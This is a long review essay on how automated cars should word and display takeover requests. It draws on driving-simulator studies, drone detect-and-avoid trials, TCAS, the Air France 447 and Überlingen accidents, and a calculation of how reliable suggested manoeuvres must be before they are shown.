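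Dou and colleagues tested 48 drivers in clear air, light fog and dense fog. The drivers got a cue about the hazard, a cue about what to do, or neither. The hazard cue improved their situation awareness and helped them make their own decisions. But when visibility was poor, the cue about what to do was the one that improved the quality of the takeover. A driver who is told about a hazard hidden in fog still has to choose a response, and can't easily see whether it is the right one.

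Some evidence goes against the explanation. Cortens and colleagues expected their picture to help most with hazards coming from the side, and drivers did need more help with those. Nearly 99% took evasive action for the roadworks ahead, but only 79% did for a car from the left and 65% for one from the right. Yet the picture helped no more with side hazards than with the roadworks. This is a weak test, because 2.5 seconds may have been too short for drivers to use what they had seen.

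In Zhou and colleagues' situation awareness scores, augmented reality beat the plain display by about 27 percentage points in the simplest scenes, 9 in the medium ones and 20 in the most complex. These scores don't support their conclusion that augmented reality has less of an advantage in simpler scenes, which would also fit the explanation. Complexity is also not quite the same as being hidden, since a driver may have a clear view of a crowded road and still not know which vehicle matters.

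In *Adding visual contextual information*, an experiment on Level 3 driving, extra information changed how people took in the scene but not whether they took over or how fast. Their decisions depended on the type of situation, including whether the surroundings contained any clues.

The explanation is therefore true only in a narrower form. A hazard cue is worth the time it takes if it gives the driver a fact that they could not have got by looking in the same few seconds and that changes what they should do. A cue about the fast traffic in Shi's experiment meets both conditions, but one about the roadworks in the Guelph simulator, which were straight ahead, meets neither.

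### Faults and hazards the system cannot name

Sometimes the problem is in the car, not on the road, and the obvious message is something like "sensor malfunction". DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a test of this message with the Technical University of Dresden. Forty-nine people spent 40 minutes on a test track in a car they believed was highly automated, but a safety driver in the passenger seat, behind a partition, was steering it with a joystick. After a few quiet laps, some got a takeover request with no apparent cause, and others got one with a "sensor malfunction" warning.

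The warning made little difference. Over the ten minutes that the researchers analysed, both groups watched the traffic about ten percent more than before. Trust in the automation was not significantly lower among the people whose request had no explanation. These measures reflect how people feel after a handover more than how well they perform one, and DEKRA does not compare how quickly or safely the two groups took control. Still, the results give no sign that a vague reason helps much.

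A vague reason may also be hard to use, because a driver who learns only that a sensor has failed doesn't know whether the car can still brake for obstacles or keep its lane. In the city experiment, telling drivers the consequence of a sensor fault helped them more than telling them the cause. The consequence of a fault is also often what the system can report most reliably. "Car cannot see lane lines" is true whether the cause is a broken camera, mud or worn paint, and it tells the driver that steering is the urgent part of the job. In these cases, "Hazard ahead" would send the driver looking for a danger on the road that isn't there.

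Sometimes the system detects an object but can't identify it. It may still have a good measurement of the object's position and speed, which the driver usually needs most. The message "Object in lane" is accurate and nearly as useful as the object's name. The name matters more when it would change the driver's response, as with a pedestrian who may step aside or a plastic bag that the car could safely hit.

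No hazard cue can help if the system doesn't detect its own error. Later in the DEKRA test, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without any warning. Nobody took control in time. Six people took control late, when the car was already partly across the line, and 40 reacted too late or not at all.

### The hazard cue for the lorry case

In the lorry case, the driver can see the lorry at a glance, so stating its location is redundant and naming it is almost redundant. A glance does not show how fast the lorry or the car behind is moving. Explaining why the system cannot handle the hazard, with "System cannot change lanes", would use four of the five available words and add little for a driver who knows that the left lane is blocked.

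The remaining message is "Lorry stopped. Left lane blocked.", which takes about two seconds to say. When it ends, the lorry is still about 180 metres ahead. The other car is about 23 metres back and will draw level in just under three seconds, so the warning about the left lane stays true while the driver decides what to do.

"Left" alone would be shorter, but it could mean either that the danger is on the left or that the driver should go left. Arabian and colleagues used the word in both senses, and their drivers could tell them apart only because the researchers had explained each one before the drive. If the left lane were empty, "Lorry stopped" would be enough. If the system couldn't identify the lorry, it could use "Obstacle stopped", which would give the driver just as much reason to brake.

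## Suggesting a manoeuvre: showing the options or naming one action

A driver who hears "Lorry stopped. Left lane blocked." still has to work out that they should brake. The system could make that step easier by marking which manoeuvres are safe, or remove it by naming one. In *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations*, a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Shively and Fern (2016) define three types of display. An informative display gives the essential facts about a hazard and no advice. A suggestive display shows a range of manoeuvres and marks which are good or bad. A directive display recommends one manoeuvre and shows when and how to carry it out.

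| Display | What the driver would see in the lorry case | What the driver still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | A plan of the road, with the lorry 240 metres ahead at 0 km/h and the other car 40 metres back in the left lane at 140 km/h | Whether the left lane is usable, whether to brake, and how hard |
| Suggestive | A red strip over the left lane until the other car has passed, and a green strip in the driver's own lane that ends about 120 metres ahead, where firm braking has to start | When to brake and how hard, or whether to slow down and pull out later |
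| Directive | A red arrow pointing back towards the driver, with the word "Brake" | Whether to obey |

Suggestive and directive displays are more alike on a two-lane road than in the air. A pilot can turn to almost any heading, climb or descend, so a display that rules out some options still leaves many others. A driver with a lorry ahead and one lane to the left can only brake or change lanes, so a display that rules out one is almost directing the driver to do the other.

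### Spheres, carpets and arrows

Eriksson's motorway experiment, with a slow vehicle ahead and faster cars coming up on the left, compared all three types (full results in Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019, *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet*). The sphere around the slow vehicle was informative, the green carpet or red barrier was suggestive, and the arrow was directive. The 25 drivers, whose average age was 26, each had six takeovers with each display. In three there was room to change lane ahead of the faster cars, and in the other three the driver had to brake and let them pass.

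| | Vibration only | Sphere | Carpet or barrier | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room to change lane: driver did so ahead of the faster cars | 96.0% | 86.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Room to change lane: driver braked | 12.0% | 33.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Room to change lane: median time to do so | 6.97 s | 6.65 s | 5.54 s | 5.54 s |
| No room: driver waited for the cars to pass | 77.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
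| No room: median time to brake | 3.56 s | 3.14 s | 3.33 s | 3.04 s |

Drivers' first reactions hardly differed between displays. They looked up at the windscreen after about 1.5 seconds and had a hand on the wheel after about two. The differences appeared when drivers had to choose a manoeuvre. When there was room to change lane, drivers with the carpet or the arrow did so about 1.4 seconds sooner than drivers with vibration alone, a difference of 44 metres at 110 km/h.

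In this scene, the sphere did not help drivers choose a manoeuvre. It was worse than no picture, since drivers who saw it braked unnecessarily in a third of their takeovers. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that drivers may have taken it for a danger sign, or that it hid how the vehicle ahead grew larger as they approached.

The safety benefit is less certain. When there was room to change lane, a driver who made the wrong choice only waited longer than necessary. The dangerous mistake was to pull out when there was no room, which forced the faster cars to brake. Drivers avoided it in 58 of 75 takeovers with vibration alone, 64 with the barrier and 63 with the arrow, and a difference of five or six could be chance. The red arrow for slowing down was always correct, yet drivers still pulled out in front of faster traffic in 12 of 75 takeovers. This is slight evidence against the idea that people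 in a hurry follow whatever stands out, though twelve seconds is not a very short time budget.

The arrow got drivers to brake sooner and harder than the barrier did, but they did not choose better manoeuvres. It may also have made them look around less, which matters most if the advice is wrong. In the scene with no room, about 70 metres after the request, drivers with the arrow had their heads turned less far from the road ahead than drivers with vibration alone. They may have felt less need to check the left lane, or may just have been looking at the arrow, which appeared in the middle of their own lane.

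The drivers also had advantages that a driver on a real road would not. They had read an explanation of each display, with a picture, and they had to take over about every two minutes. In the drives with vibration alone and with the arrow, the two scenes strictly alternated, so an attentive driver could have guessed which came next. Even so, other studies also found benefits. Eriksson and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which coloured carpets, or a carpet and an arrow together, helped drivers choose correctly. Shi and colleagues' red and green lane markings, tested five years later, led drivers to brake and steer more gently.

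### How much a head start is worth

An arrow might help by sparing the driver a decision, or by letting the driver prepare the movement sooner. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, examined only preparation. Forty-five people, with an average age of 23, watched videos filmed from a car driving itself along an empty four-lane road. A cue appeared for three-quarters of a second. A sign then showed a new lane or speed, and people pressed a left or right button to show which way to change. Half of the cues indicated whether the sign would be about lane or speed, but not the direction, so they were more like "Get ready to change lane" than "Change lane left".

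People responded in 585 milliseconds on average after an informative cue and 628 after an uninformative one. They made mistakes less than 1% of the time with either. In half of the trials, people first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real German word, which stood in for a distraction such as a phone call. The informative cue saved 50 milliseconds without this interruption and 37 with it. People were also about 30 milliseconds slower at the word task after an informative cue, presumably because they were holding a prepared action in mind.

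Each person did 240 trials, so Berger and colleagues could reliably measure differences of a few hundredths of a second, which a driving simulator would miss. The results show that people respond faster when they know the kind of action in advance, and that an interruption removes part of this gain. The experiment gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a car. At 110 km/h, a car travels 1.3 metres in the 43 milliseconds gained and 40 centimetres in the 13 milliseconds lost to the interruption. A real phone call could do far more harm, since it comes without warning and may last longer than a word on a screen.

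The button task also can't show whether a cue helps people choose well, because the sign gave everyone the answer and there was no traffic to check. It doesn't show what happens on a driver's first takeover either. The interruption reduced the cue's benefit only after some practice, and the reduction disappeared with more practice. Preparation saved hundredths of a second in the button task, while the carpet and arrow saved more than a second in the simulator, so most of the saving in the simulator probably came from making the decision easier.

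Berger and colleagues recommend giving informative cues and muting incoming calls during a takeover. Muting calls would go further than the UN rule on pausing films and games, which covers only the car's own screens.

### Drone pilots and coloured bands

Much of the evidence on suggestive displays comes from research on drones. A drone pilot on the ground cannot look out for other aircraft, so has to use a traffic display to keep a safe distance from them. In NASA's tests, a pilot lost separation when another aircraft was within 450 feet (about 140 metres) vertically, was on course to pass within 4,000 feet (1.2 kilometres) horizontally, and was less than about 35 seconds from coming that close. The pilots usually had more than a minute's warning. Unless the conflict was urgent, they had to agree any change of course with an air traffic controller first, which added about ten seconds to their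 response.

In the first of three simulations that Shively and Fern describe, pilots responded significantly faster with an advanced display than with a basic one. They lost separation in roughly a third of encounters with the advanced display and half with the basic one, but the difference was not significant. The advanced display also combined several tools, so it was unclear which had helped.

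Rorie and Fern (2015), in *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots*, therefore tested the tools separately. Nine drone pilots flew a simulated Reaper, a large military drone, with four different displays. One gave only information about other aircraft. Another added a planning tool that let the pilot propose a heading or altitude and see how dangerous it would be. A third instead added a single recommended manoeuvre, and the fourth had both. The recommendation cut the time pilots spent entering a manoeuvre by between 46% and 70%. It also cut the total time from alert to final command by a third, though with so few pilots this was not statistically significant.

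Some of the time was saved because the software had already entered its recommendation into the autopilot controls. Pilots who agreed with it, as they did 70% of the time, only had to send it. They did not start responding any sooner. The experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having the controls already set. An Air Force study that Shively and Fern summarise found that pilots responded faster with coloured bands than with either plain information or directive advice, but that difference was not significant either. These tests therefore don't settle whether pilots respond faster with directive advice than with a good suggestive display.

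The evidence for suggestive displays over plain information is much better. In *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016), sixteen military drone pilots each flew with four displays. One had no guidance and one had the planning tool. The other two drew bands around the drone's symbol to show which headings would lead to a conflict, with similar markings for height. One of these used yellow bands for any conflict, and the other changed the bands' colour with the severity of the danger. *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays* (Monk and Roberts, 2016) reports what the same pilots thought of the displays.

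| Display | Encounters in which the pilot lost separation | Pilots' rating compared with no guidance (3 = about the same, 5 = significantly better) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Just under 20% | – |
| Planning tool | About 10% | 2.6 |
| Yellow bands | 6% | 3.8 |
| Bands coloured by severity | 4% | 4.8 |

Both sets of bands did significantly better than no guidance. The earlier briefing by Shively and Fern gives lower loss rates for the same trial, from 9% without guidance to none with the severity bands. The two documents probably counted losses differently. In the later report, the only losses with the severity bands happened when the aircraft were already moving apart, and the system had given no alert for them.

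More time did not make up for missing guidance. Even with 70 to 80 seconds' warning, pilots without guidance lost separation in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 for the other three displays combined. Some chose a manoeuvre that was too small, and others turned back to their planned route too early. When pilots had less than ten seconds' warning, those with the bands were often ready to act at once because they had watched red spread towards their heading. A driver reading a book would not get this benefit, because it depends on watching the display before the alert.

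The pilots' opinions did not always match their performance. They lost separation about half as often with the planning tool as without guidance, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But they rated the tool worse than no guidance, and half of them ranked it last. They had to drag an arrow to each heading they wanted to test, and the answer disappeared after five seconds. Their workload was higher than with the severity bands on five of six scales. A designer who relied on ratings alone would have dropped a tool that may have prevented many losses of separation, although the bands gave the same information with less effort.

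Half of the pilots flew with simulated sensor error, which made other aircraft jump about on the display. They lost separation about as often as the pilots with perfect data, and no more severely. But the jumps set off false alerts, so these pilots sometimes avoided aircraft that were a safe 500 feet above or below them. The simulated error was fairly mild. Altitude readings jumped by an average of 18 feet from one to the next, about half as much as in flight tests. Each group also had only eight pilots. The results suggest that bands can tolerate some noise, but not that they would still help if they marked the wrong side.

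### Bands, areas and a single route

The FAA repeated the comparison with a wider range of pilots in *An Investigation of Minimum Information Requirements* (Williams, Caddigan and Zingale, 2017). In a simulation, 32 pilots, some with no drone experience, met over 1,000 other aircraft, using two different control stations. Bands again significantly reduced losses of separation compared with a basic display. So did map shading that showed where not to fly, which may have worked even better. A marker for the point where the two aircraft would come closest made no significant difference. Like the sphere in the driving experiment, it showed pilots the danger but not how to avoid it.

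The results supported a decision by RTCA, a US aviation standards body, to include bands in the minimum requirements for these displays. *UAS Pilot Traffic Avoidance Maneuver Preferences, Response Times, and ATC Interaction Decisions* (Williams, Caddigan and Zingale, 2018), a second analysis of the same data, found that pilots also responded significantly faster with the bands and the shaded areas. These displays made pilots more likely to turn, while the basic display and the marker made them more likely to climb or descend. A suggestive display can therefore influence which manoeuvre an operator chooses without naming one, so designers should check that it doesn't favour a poor manoeuvre.

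Drone pilots may still prefer to be given a single route. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, showed nine professional remote pilots videos of two systems. One used bands to show which headings to avoid, and the other advised a complete route. Eight pilots preferred the route and one had no preference. They also gave the route higher scores for trust and competence, and felt that it involved less risk. This doesn't contradict the NASA ratings, because no pilot in NASA's bands trial had a display that advised a single route. But the pilots in the 2026 study only watched videos, so it can't show whether they would have flown better with the route, and opinions and performance can differ, as they did with the planning tool.

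When there is almost no time left, the type of display may hardly matter. In *Maintain and Regain Well Clear*, Monk and Roberts gave ten pilots conflicts in which it was already too late to keep a safe distance. The display advised them how to restore it, either with a narrow range of headings or heights or with just an arrow. Pilots took 9.2 seconds to finish responding with the range and 9.3 with the arrow. They followed the advice in 359 of 365 cases. Losses of separation were somewhat less severe with the range, but the difference was not statistically significant.

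Monk and Roberts also tested whether to mark safe headings with green bands. Before separation was lost, pilots with green bands took a second longer to start responding than those with only the yellow and red bands, though their total response times did not differ significantly. Each group had only five pilots, but a driver has less time to spare than they did, so a car display might do better to mark only the blocked lane.

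### Why airliners give a bare command

Airliners have used directive advice for decades. Their Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks signals from other aircraft. It first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" with the other aircraft marked on a display. The pilots look for it and get ready, but do not manoeuvre. If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. This is a command such as "Climb" or "Descend", with the required rate shown on an instrument but no reason given for the choice of direction.

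One good reason to give only a command is time. According to *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, by Smith, Rorie and colleagues, pilots have to respond to a first resolution advisory within 5 seconds and to any later one within 2.5. In one of Shively and Fern's simulations, ten pilots took an average of 3.6 seconds to respond to a resolution advisory, compared with 7.4 seconds for an urgent warning with bands. Some of that difference may be due to the advisory's greater urgency rather than its simplicity.

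A second reason is that the manoeuvres have to be coordinated. If both crews chose for themselves, both might climb. When both aircraft carry TCAS, their systems exchange signals so that one crew gets "Climb" and the other "Descend". A pilot who does something else could undo this coordination, as happened in the collision over Überlingen in 2002. A third reason is that airline pilots practise these advisories in simulators, and their procedures require them to comply even if a controller has said something else. Because they have already agreed to follow the command, it needs less explanation.

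Even so, pilots do not always comply. In Shively and Fern's simulation, some ignored an advisory or flew the opposite way because they could see that obeying might bring them into a new conflict with another aircraft. The drone's own sensors had found these aircraft, but TCAS could not detect them because they had no transponder, the device that sends out the signals it relies on. A bare command works less well when the operator has relevant information that the system lacks.

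Operators are also less likely to follow recommendations that keep changing. Smith and colleagues had sixteen drone pilots use a newer system that could recalculate its recommended heading every five seconds. The pilots saw no need to follow each update when the drone was already turning. Most also opposed letting the system carry out the manoeuvre without them, although they liked having the command already entered and ready to send.

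### Which of these reasons apply to a driver

Lack of time is an even stronger reason to give a command in a car than in an aircraft, since the driver in the lorry case must start braking within four seconds to make a firm stop rather than a hard one. However, an airline pilot has usually had a traffic advisory first and is already monitoring the other aircraft, while the driver who is reading would get the alert and the command at the same moment. An early notice could serve as the traffic advisory when a problem is predictable well in advance, such as the end of a motorway, but not when the sensors first detect the lorry at 240 metres.

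The second reason mostly fails. The driver coming up on the left hasn't been told to slow down or make room, so advice to change lane depends on a guess about what that driver will do. Advice to brake also depends on another driver, but only on the one behind keeping enough distance to stop, which drivers are supposed to do anyway.

Drivers are also not required to obey a display, and few have ever practised an emergency takeover. In Eriksson and colleagues' experiment, drivers who had just read what the arrow meant still pulled out in 16% of the takeovers where it meant they should slow down. The drone pilots followed the advice 98% of the time. The tasks were too different to compare these rates directly, but the experiment gives no reason to expect an untrained driver to obey as reliably as a pilot. Giving the reason for the advice may therefore matter more in a car, since a driver who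 knows that the left lane is blocked is less likely to swerve into it.

If the system can reliably determine that braking is right and the car can brake, it could brake itself instead of telling the driver to. This option hardly arises with TCAS, because the pilots are already flying the aircraft. A command is most useful for a manoeuvre that the system can work out but not carry out, which in the lorry case means changing lane. That is also where a mistake would be most dangerous. Drivers in the simulator changed lane just as reliably and quickly with the green carpet as with the arrow, so little is lost by showing that the lane is free and letting the driver check it. The case for a command may be stronger when the driver can't see enough to check, as Dou and colleagues' results in fog suggest.

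For the lorry case, the best choice is probably a command with the fact that justifies it: "Brake. Left lane blocked." This takes about 1.6 seconds to say. The first word starts the right response even if the driver misses the rest, and the driver can check the left lane in the mirror. The message omits "Lorry stopped", which matters less once the driver is braking and can see how quickly the gap is closing. Some evidence supports combining the two kinds of advice. NASA's pilots lost separation least often when they had both the planning tool and a recommended manoeuvre, although the difference was not significant.

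The system should also not change its advice once it has given it. Soon after the other car draws level, the left lane will be free, and software that kept recalculating the best manoeuvre might then switch from "Brake" to "Change lane left". By then the driver should already be braking firmly, and pulling out at a much lower speed into 140 km/h traffic would be a new hazard.

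## When the suggested manoeuvre is wrong

The drivers in Eriksson's and Arabian's experiments always got correct advice, so the results can't show what happens when a message such as "Brake. Left lane blocked." is wrong about the manoeuvre or the lane. On the road, the advice will sometimes be wrong, probably more often than the system's general record suggests, because handovers happen when the software encounters a situation it can't handle.

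Most obviously, the system can misread the scene, as when the sensors miss a motorcycle and the display marks the left lane as free. Its advice can also conflict with another source, for instance if the navigation voice says "Keep left" just as the takeover request says "Brake". Some advice is correct but impossible to follow in time. "Change lane now" is useless if the gap will close in two seconds, because a driver who was reading needs about that long to get their hands and feet into place.

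Advice can also go out of date while the driver is acting on it. Suppose the car in the left lane were 80 metres back instead of 40. It would take nearly ten seconds to draw level, and "Change lane left" would be defensible. But if the driver first brakes firmly for two seconds, losing about 29 km/h, the gap shrinks to 55 metres and the other car is less than three and a half seconds away. Most of that change comes from the driver's braking, which the system could not have taken into account when it gave the advice.

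### Wrong advice about ice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested wrong advice in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. They chose icing because a pilot has to know where the ice is to respond correctly. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, or stop producing enough lift, and the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power for a wing stall, but pulls back and raises the flaps for a tailplane stall.

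Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid. Nine had a status display (an informative display, in the terms used for drones), which showed where the ice was. The other nine had a command display, which showed what to do about it. The information was right 70% of the time.

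*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, reports that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Inaccurate information raised the stall rate about five times as much as accurate information lowered it.

Those percentages combine the two displays. Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information hurt performance more when it came as a command, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Commands are likely worse because they let the pilot skip working out a response. A pilot who reads "ice on the tailplane" still has to do that, and may notice in the process that the shaking of the aircraft doesn't fit. But pilots with the status display also did worse with wrong information than pilots with no aid at all. The same is presumably true of hazard cues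 in cars.

Crocoll and Coury found much the same pattern in 1990 with a very different task. People identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence exercise, using either information about each aircraft or a recommendation. The two aids helped about equally when they were right, but when they were wrong, people did worse with the recommendation. Similar results from such different tasks make it less likely that the icing result was due to an oddity of the simulator.

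### From informing to deciding

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, including these two, to see what happens as automation takes over more of a task. They ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with measures of how people did. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

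| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people take over after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

People performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse after it failed. This trade-off was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommend keeping people involved in choosing the action if taking over after a failure is a serious concern.

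The −0.90 needs care, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. A breakdown also differs from wrong advice, because the automation stops and people have to do the task themselves, whereas a driver given wrong advice still sees an arrow. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment and Crocoll and Coury's count only towards the figure for normal performance. However, the meta-analysis treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, so the third row includes some evidence about it, mixed with other measures.

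The individual experiments also disagree widely, with correlations from −1 to +0.91 for workload and from −1 to +0.60 for situation awareness. David Kaber, who ran several of these experiments, has criticised the approach partly because of such inconsistencies. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict how people will perform with a complex system. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off and argues that simplifying or elaborating the model can address some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning's objection seems strongest for places like control rooms, where many people and systems interact. A driver's choice between braking and changing lane is closer to what the experiments tested.

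### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the two copilots in the cockpit had to fly by hand at high altitude, which neither had trained for. The aeroplane climbed, stalled, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

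Each pilot's main display included a flight director, a directive display whose green crossbars show where to point the nose. The crossbars disappeared and came back by themselves as the speed measurements failed and recovered, whereas the autopilot would have stayed off until someone pressed a button. About 21 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the crossbars came back in a mode that called for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute (30 metres per second), roughly the aeroplane's climb rate at the time. Later, for almost a minute, they called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The stall warning was sounding for most of that time, and the way out of a stall is to lower the nose. The pilots would have had to read a separate line of text to find out that the mode had changed.

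The flight recorder did not store the position of the crossbars, so the investigators had to reconstruct it, with less precision at some moments than at others. They established that the crossbars disappeared and reappeared several times, that their mode changed, and that the crew never switched them off, although the procedure for unreliable airspeed requires it. During the stall warning, the pilot flying kept the nose close to where the crossbars pointed, on average slightly above it. BEA thought the crossbars had probably influenced him but was not certain that he followed them. In the trade press, AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) is less careful, because its headline presents the possibility that he followed them almost as a finding.

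The crossbars also can't have prompted the initial climb, because the aeroplane was already climbing fast before they indicated one. The BEA lists them among several possible reasons the crew did not act on the stall warning. Others include the crew's lack of practice with stalls and brief earlier warnings that may have seemed false.

BEA's conclusions about the display's design are inferences, though reasonable ones. It argued that pilots find guidance more credible when it disappears and then comes back, because they assume the system shows it only when it is valid. It recommended that the European regulator review whether pilots should have to switch the crossbars back on manually. It also wanted the crossbars to disappear, or give suitable orders, whenever the stall warning sounds. One accident can't show how many other crews would have trusted the crossbars, but the software's logic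 was clearly faulty, because it checked only that it could calculate guidance and ignored whether following it was still a good idea.

### Überlingen

The collision over Überlingen, on the German shore of Lake Constance, shows what can happen when a crew receives conflicting instructions. A Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided on 1 July 2002, and 71 people died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators. The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the impact, told the Tupolev's crew to descend, according to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*. They started down about five seconds later. Two seconds after that, their TCAS commanded a climb, while the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Boeing's crew obeyed their TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so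 both aircraft descended.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* quotes the investigators' immediate causes. Air traffic control did not notice in time that the aircraft were getting too close, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after TCAS advised them to climb. In this case the onboard advice was right, but it failed because the crew were already following a contrary instruction when it came.

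Why they did not change course is harder to establish. When the controller repeated the instruction, he said the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but it was at ten o'clock, ahead and to the left. *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, by an analyst at RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, suggests that the crew may have thought there was a third aircraft that TCAS was not showing. In the analyst's view, the final report confirmed this. If so, the crew could reconcile the two instructions, because each could be right about a different aircraft. The word "Climb" does not identify the aircraft to avoid, and the crew had little time to compare the controller's words with their traffic display.

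The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The investigators recommended that aircraft send TCAS commands to controllers automatically, according to a passage quoted on a pilots' forum in *Sky-crashGuide report released* (2004).

Car makers have an easier problem, because they control most of the sources of advice in the car. They can silence the navigation and make sure that the collision warning and the takeover request use the same assessment of the road. But a passenger may still shout "Go left!", and the driver has no rule for whom to obey. A reason the driver can check, such as "Left lane blocked", at least gives them a way to decide.

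### How reliable the advice must be

Bragg and colleagues conclude from the icing experiment that commands may be preferable when a pilot must respond at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They think a status display may be better when a wrong action would have severe consequences or there is more time. This is sensible but does not settle the lorry case, where the driver has very little time and a wrong lane change could kill someone. A designer needs some way to weigh the urgency of a response against the severity of a wrong one.

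Let *b* be what the operator gains from correct advice, compared with getting no advice, and *c* what they lose from wrong advice. If the advice is correct with probability *r*, the average gain from showing it is

*rb* − (1 − *r*)*c*

This is positive when

*r* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

If a wrong suggestion does as much harm as a right one does good, suggestions are worth showing when more than half of them are right. If a wrong suggestion does nine times as much harm, more than 90% of them have to be right.

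The icing experiment provides estimates of both. Correct information cut stalls from 30 per 100 approaches to about 18, so *b* is roughly 12. Wrong information raised them to about 89, so *c* is roughly 59. The threshold is therefore 59/(12 + 59), or 83%, but the aid was right only 70% of the time. At that reliability, pilots would stall in about 39 of 100 approaches, compared with 30 without the aid. At 90%, they would stall in about 25. These figures pool the two displays, so the threshold for commands alone is probably higher.

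The calculation treats *b* and *c* as fixed, but they probably aren't. People who have seen an aid work hundreds of times may stop checking it, so each rare mistake does more damage. With a 95% reliable aid, pilots might stall in more than 89% of the cases where it was wrong, and the threshold would then rise with the reliability. Designers also need to measure *r* in the unusual scenes that lead to handovers, where a car that judges the next lane correctly 99.9% of the time in ordinary driving may do much worse.

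Different manoeuvres need different thresholds. If the system wrongly advises braking, the driver slows down for nothing and may annoy or endanger whoever is behind. If this does about as much harm as correct advice to brake does good, the threshold is 50%. If wrong advice to change lane does a hundred times as much harm as correct advice does good, the threshold is 99%. These ratios are guesses, but even large errors in them would leave a wide gap between the two thresholds. A system could therefore reasonably say "Brake" on evidence far too weak for "Change lane left".

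A designer choosing between two displays should compare them with each other rather than with showing nothing. Drivers changed lane no faster or more often with Eriksson's arrow than with the green carpet, so the arrow's advantage over the carpet, *b*, was close to zero. If a wrong arrow does any more harm than a wrong carpet, the threshold for preferring the arrow is close to 100%.

### Making wrong advice less harmful

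Given the threshold, an obvious remedy is for the system to withhold advice when its confidence is low. Suppose the icing aid could detect most of its own mistakes. Out of 100 pieces of information, 30 are wrong, and it withholds 24 of those along with 9 correct ones. Of the remaining 67, 91% are right, which is above the threshold. If pilots did as well when information was withheld as the pilots who had no aid, pilots would stall in about 26 of 100 approaches overall, compared with 39 when everything is shown and 30 when nothing is.

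This works only if the system's estimated uncertainty is high when its suggestion is likely to be wrong. If the sensors miss a motorcycle altogether, that estimate may stay low. Withdrawal also has to be unambiguous. Drivers who expect an arrow might take its absence to mean that they need do nothing, so the takeover request should continue, and so should the hazard cue if it is still reliable. After Air France 447, it is also hard to defend guidance that returns automatically. A pilot might have time to switch guidance back on, but a driver with eight seconds doesn't, so once the car has withdrawn a suggested manoeuvre, it should leave it off for the rest of that takeover.

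The system could also display its current confidence level and let the operator decide. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots who saw an icing aid's current confidence stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working.

Showing the hazard beside the advice helps if the operator can check for the hazard. A driver can look in the mirror to see whether the left lane is blocked. A pilot can't see ice on the tailplane from the cockpit, so naming its location gives the pilot a reason but little chance to test it. If one sensor error produces both the advice and the reason, the two will agree, and the operator may take the agreement as confirmation. The reason is worth including only when the operator has the time and means to check it.

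It seems safer to mark forbidden directions than recommended ones, at least on a road. If the system wrongly marks a free left lane red, the driver brakes and loses some time, but if it wrongly marks a blocked lane green, the driver may steer into a collision. A display that uses only red can still fail to mark a blocked lane, but a driver who sees no marking has less reason to skip checking the mirror than one who sees green. A display should never mark a lane as safe unless the evidence clears the higher threshold.

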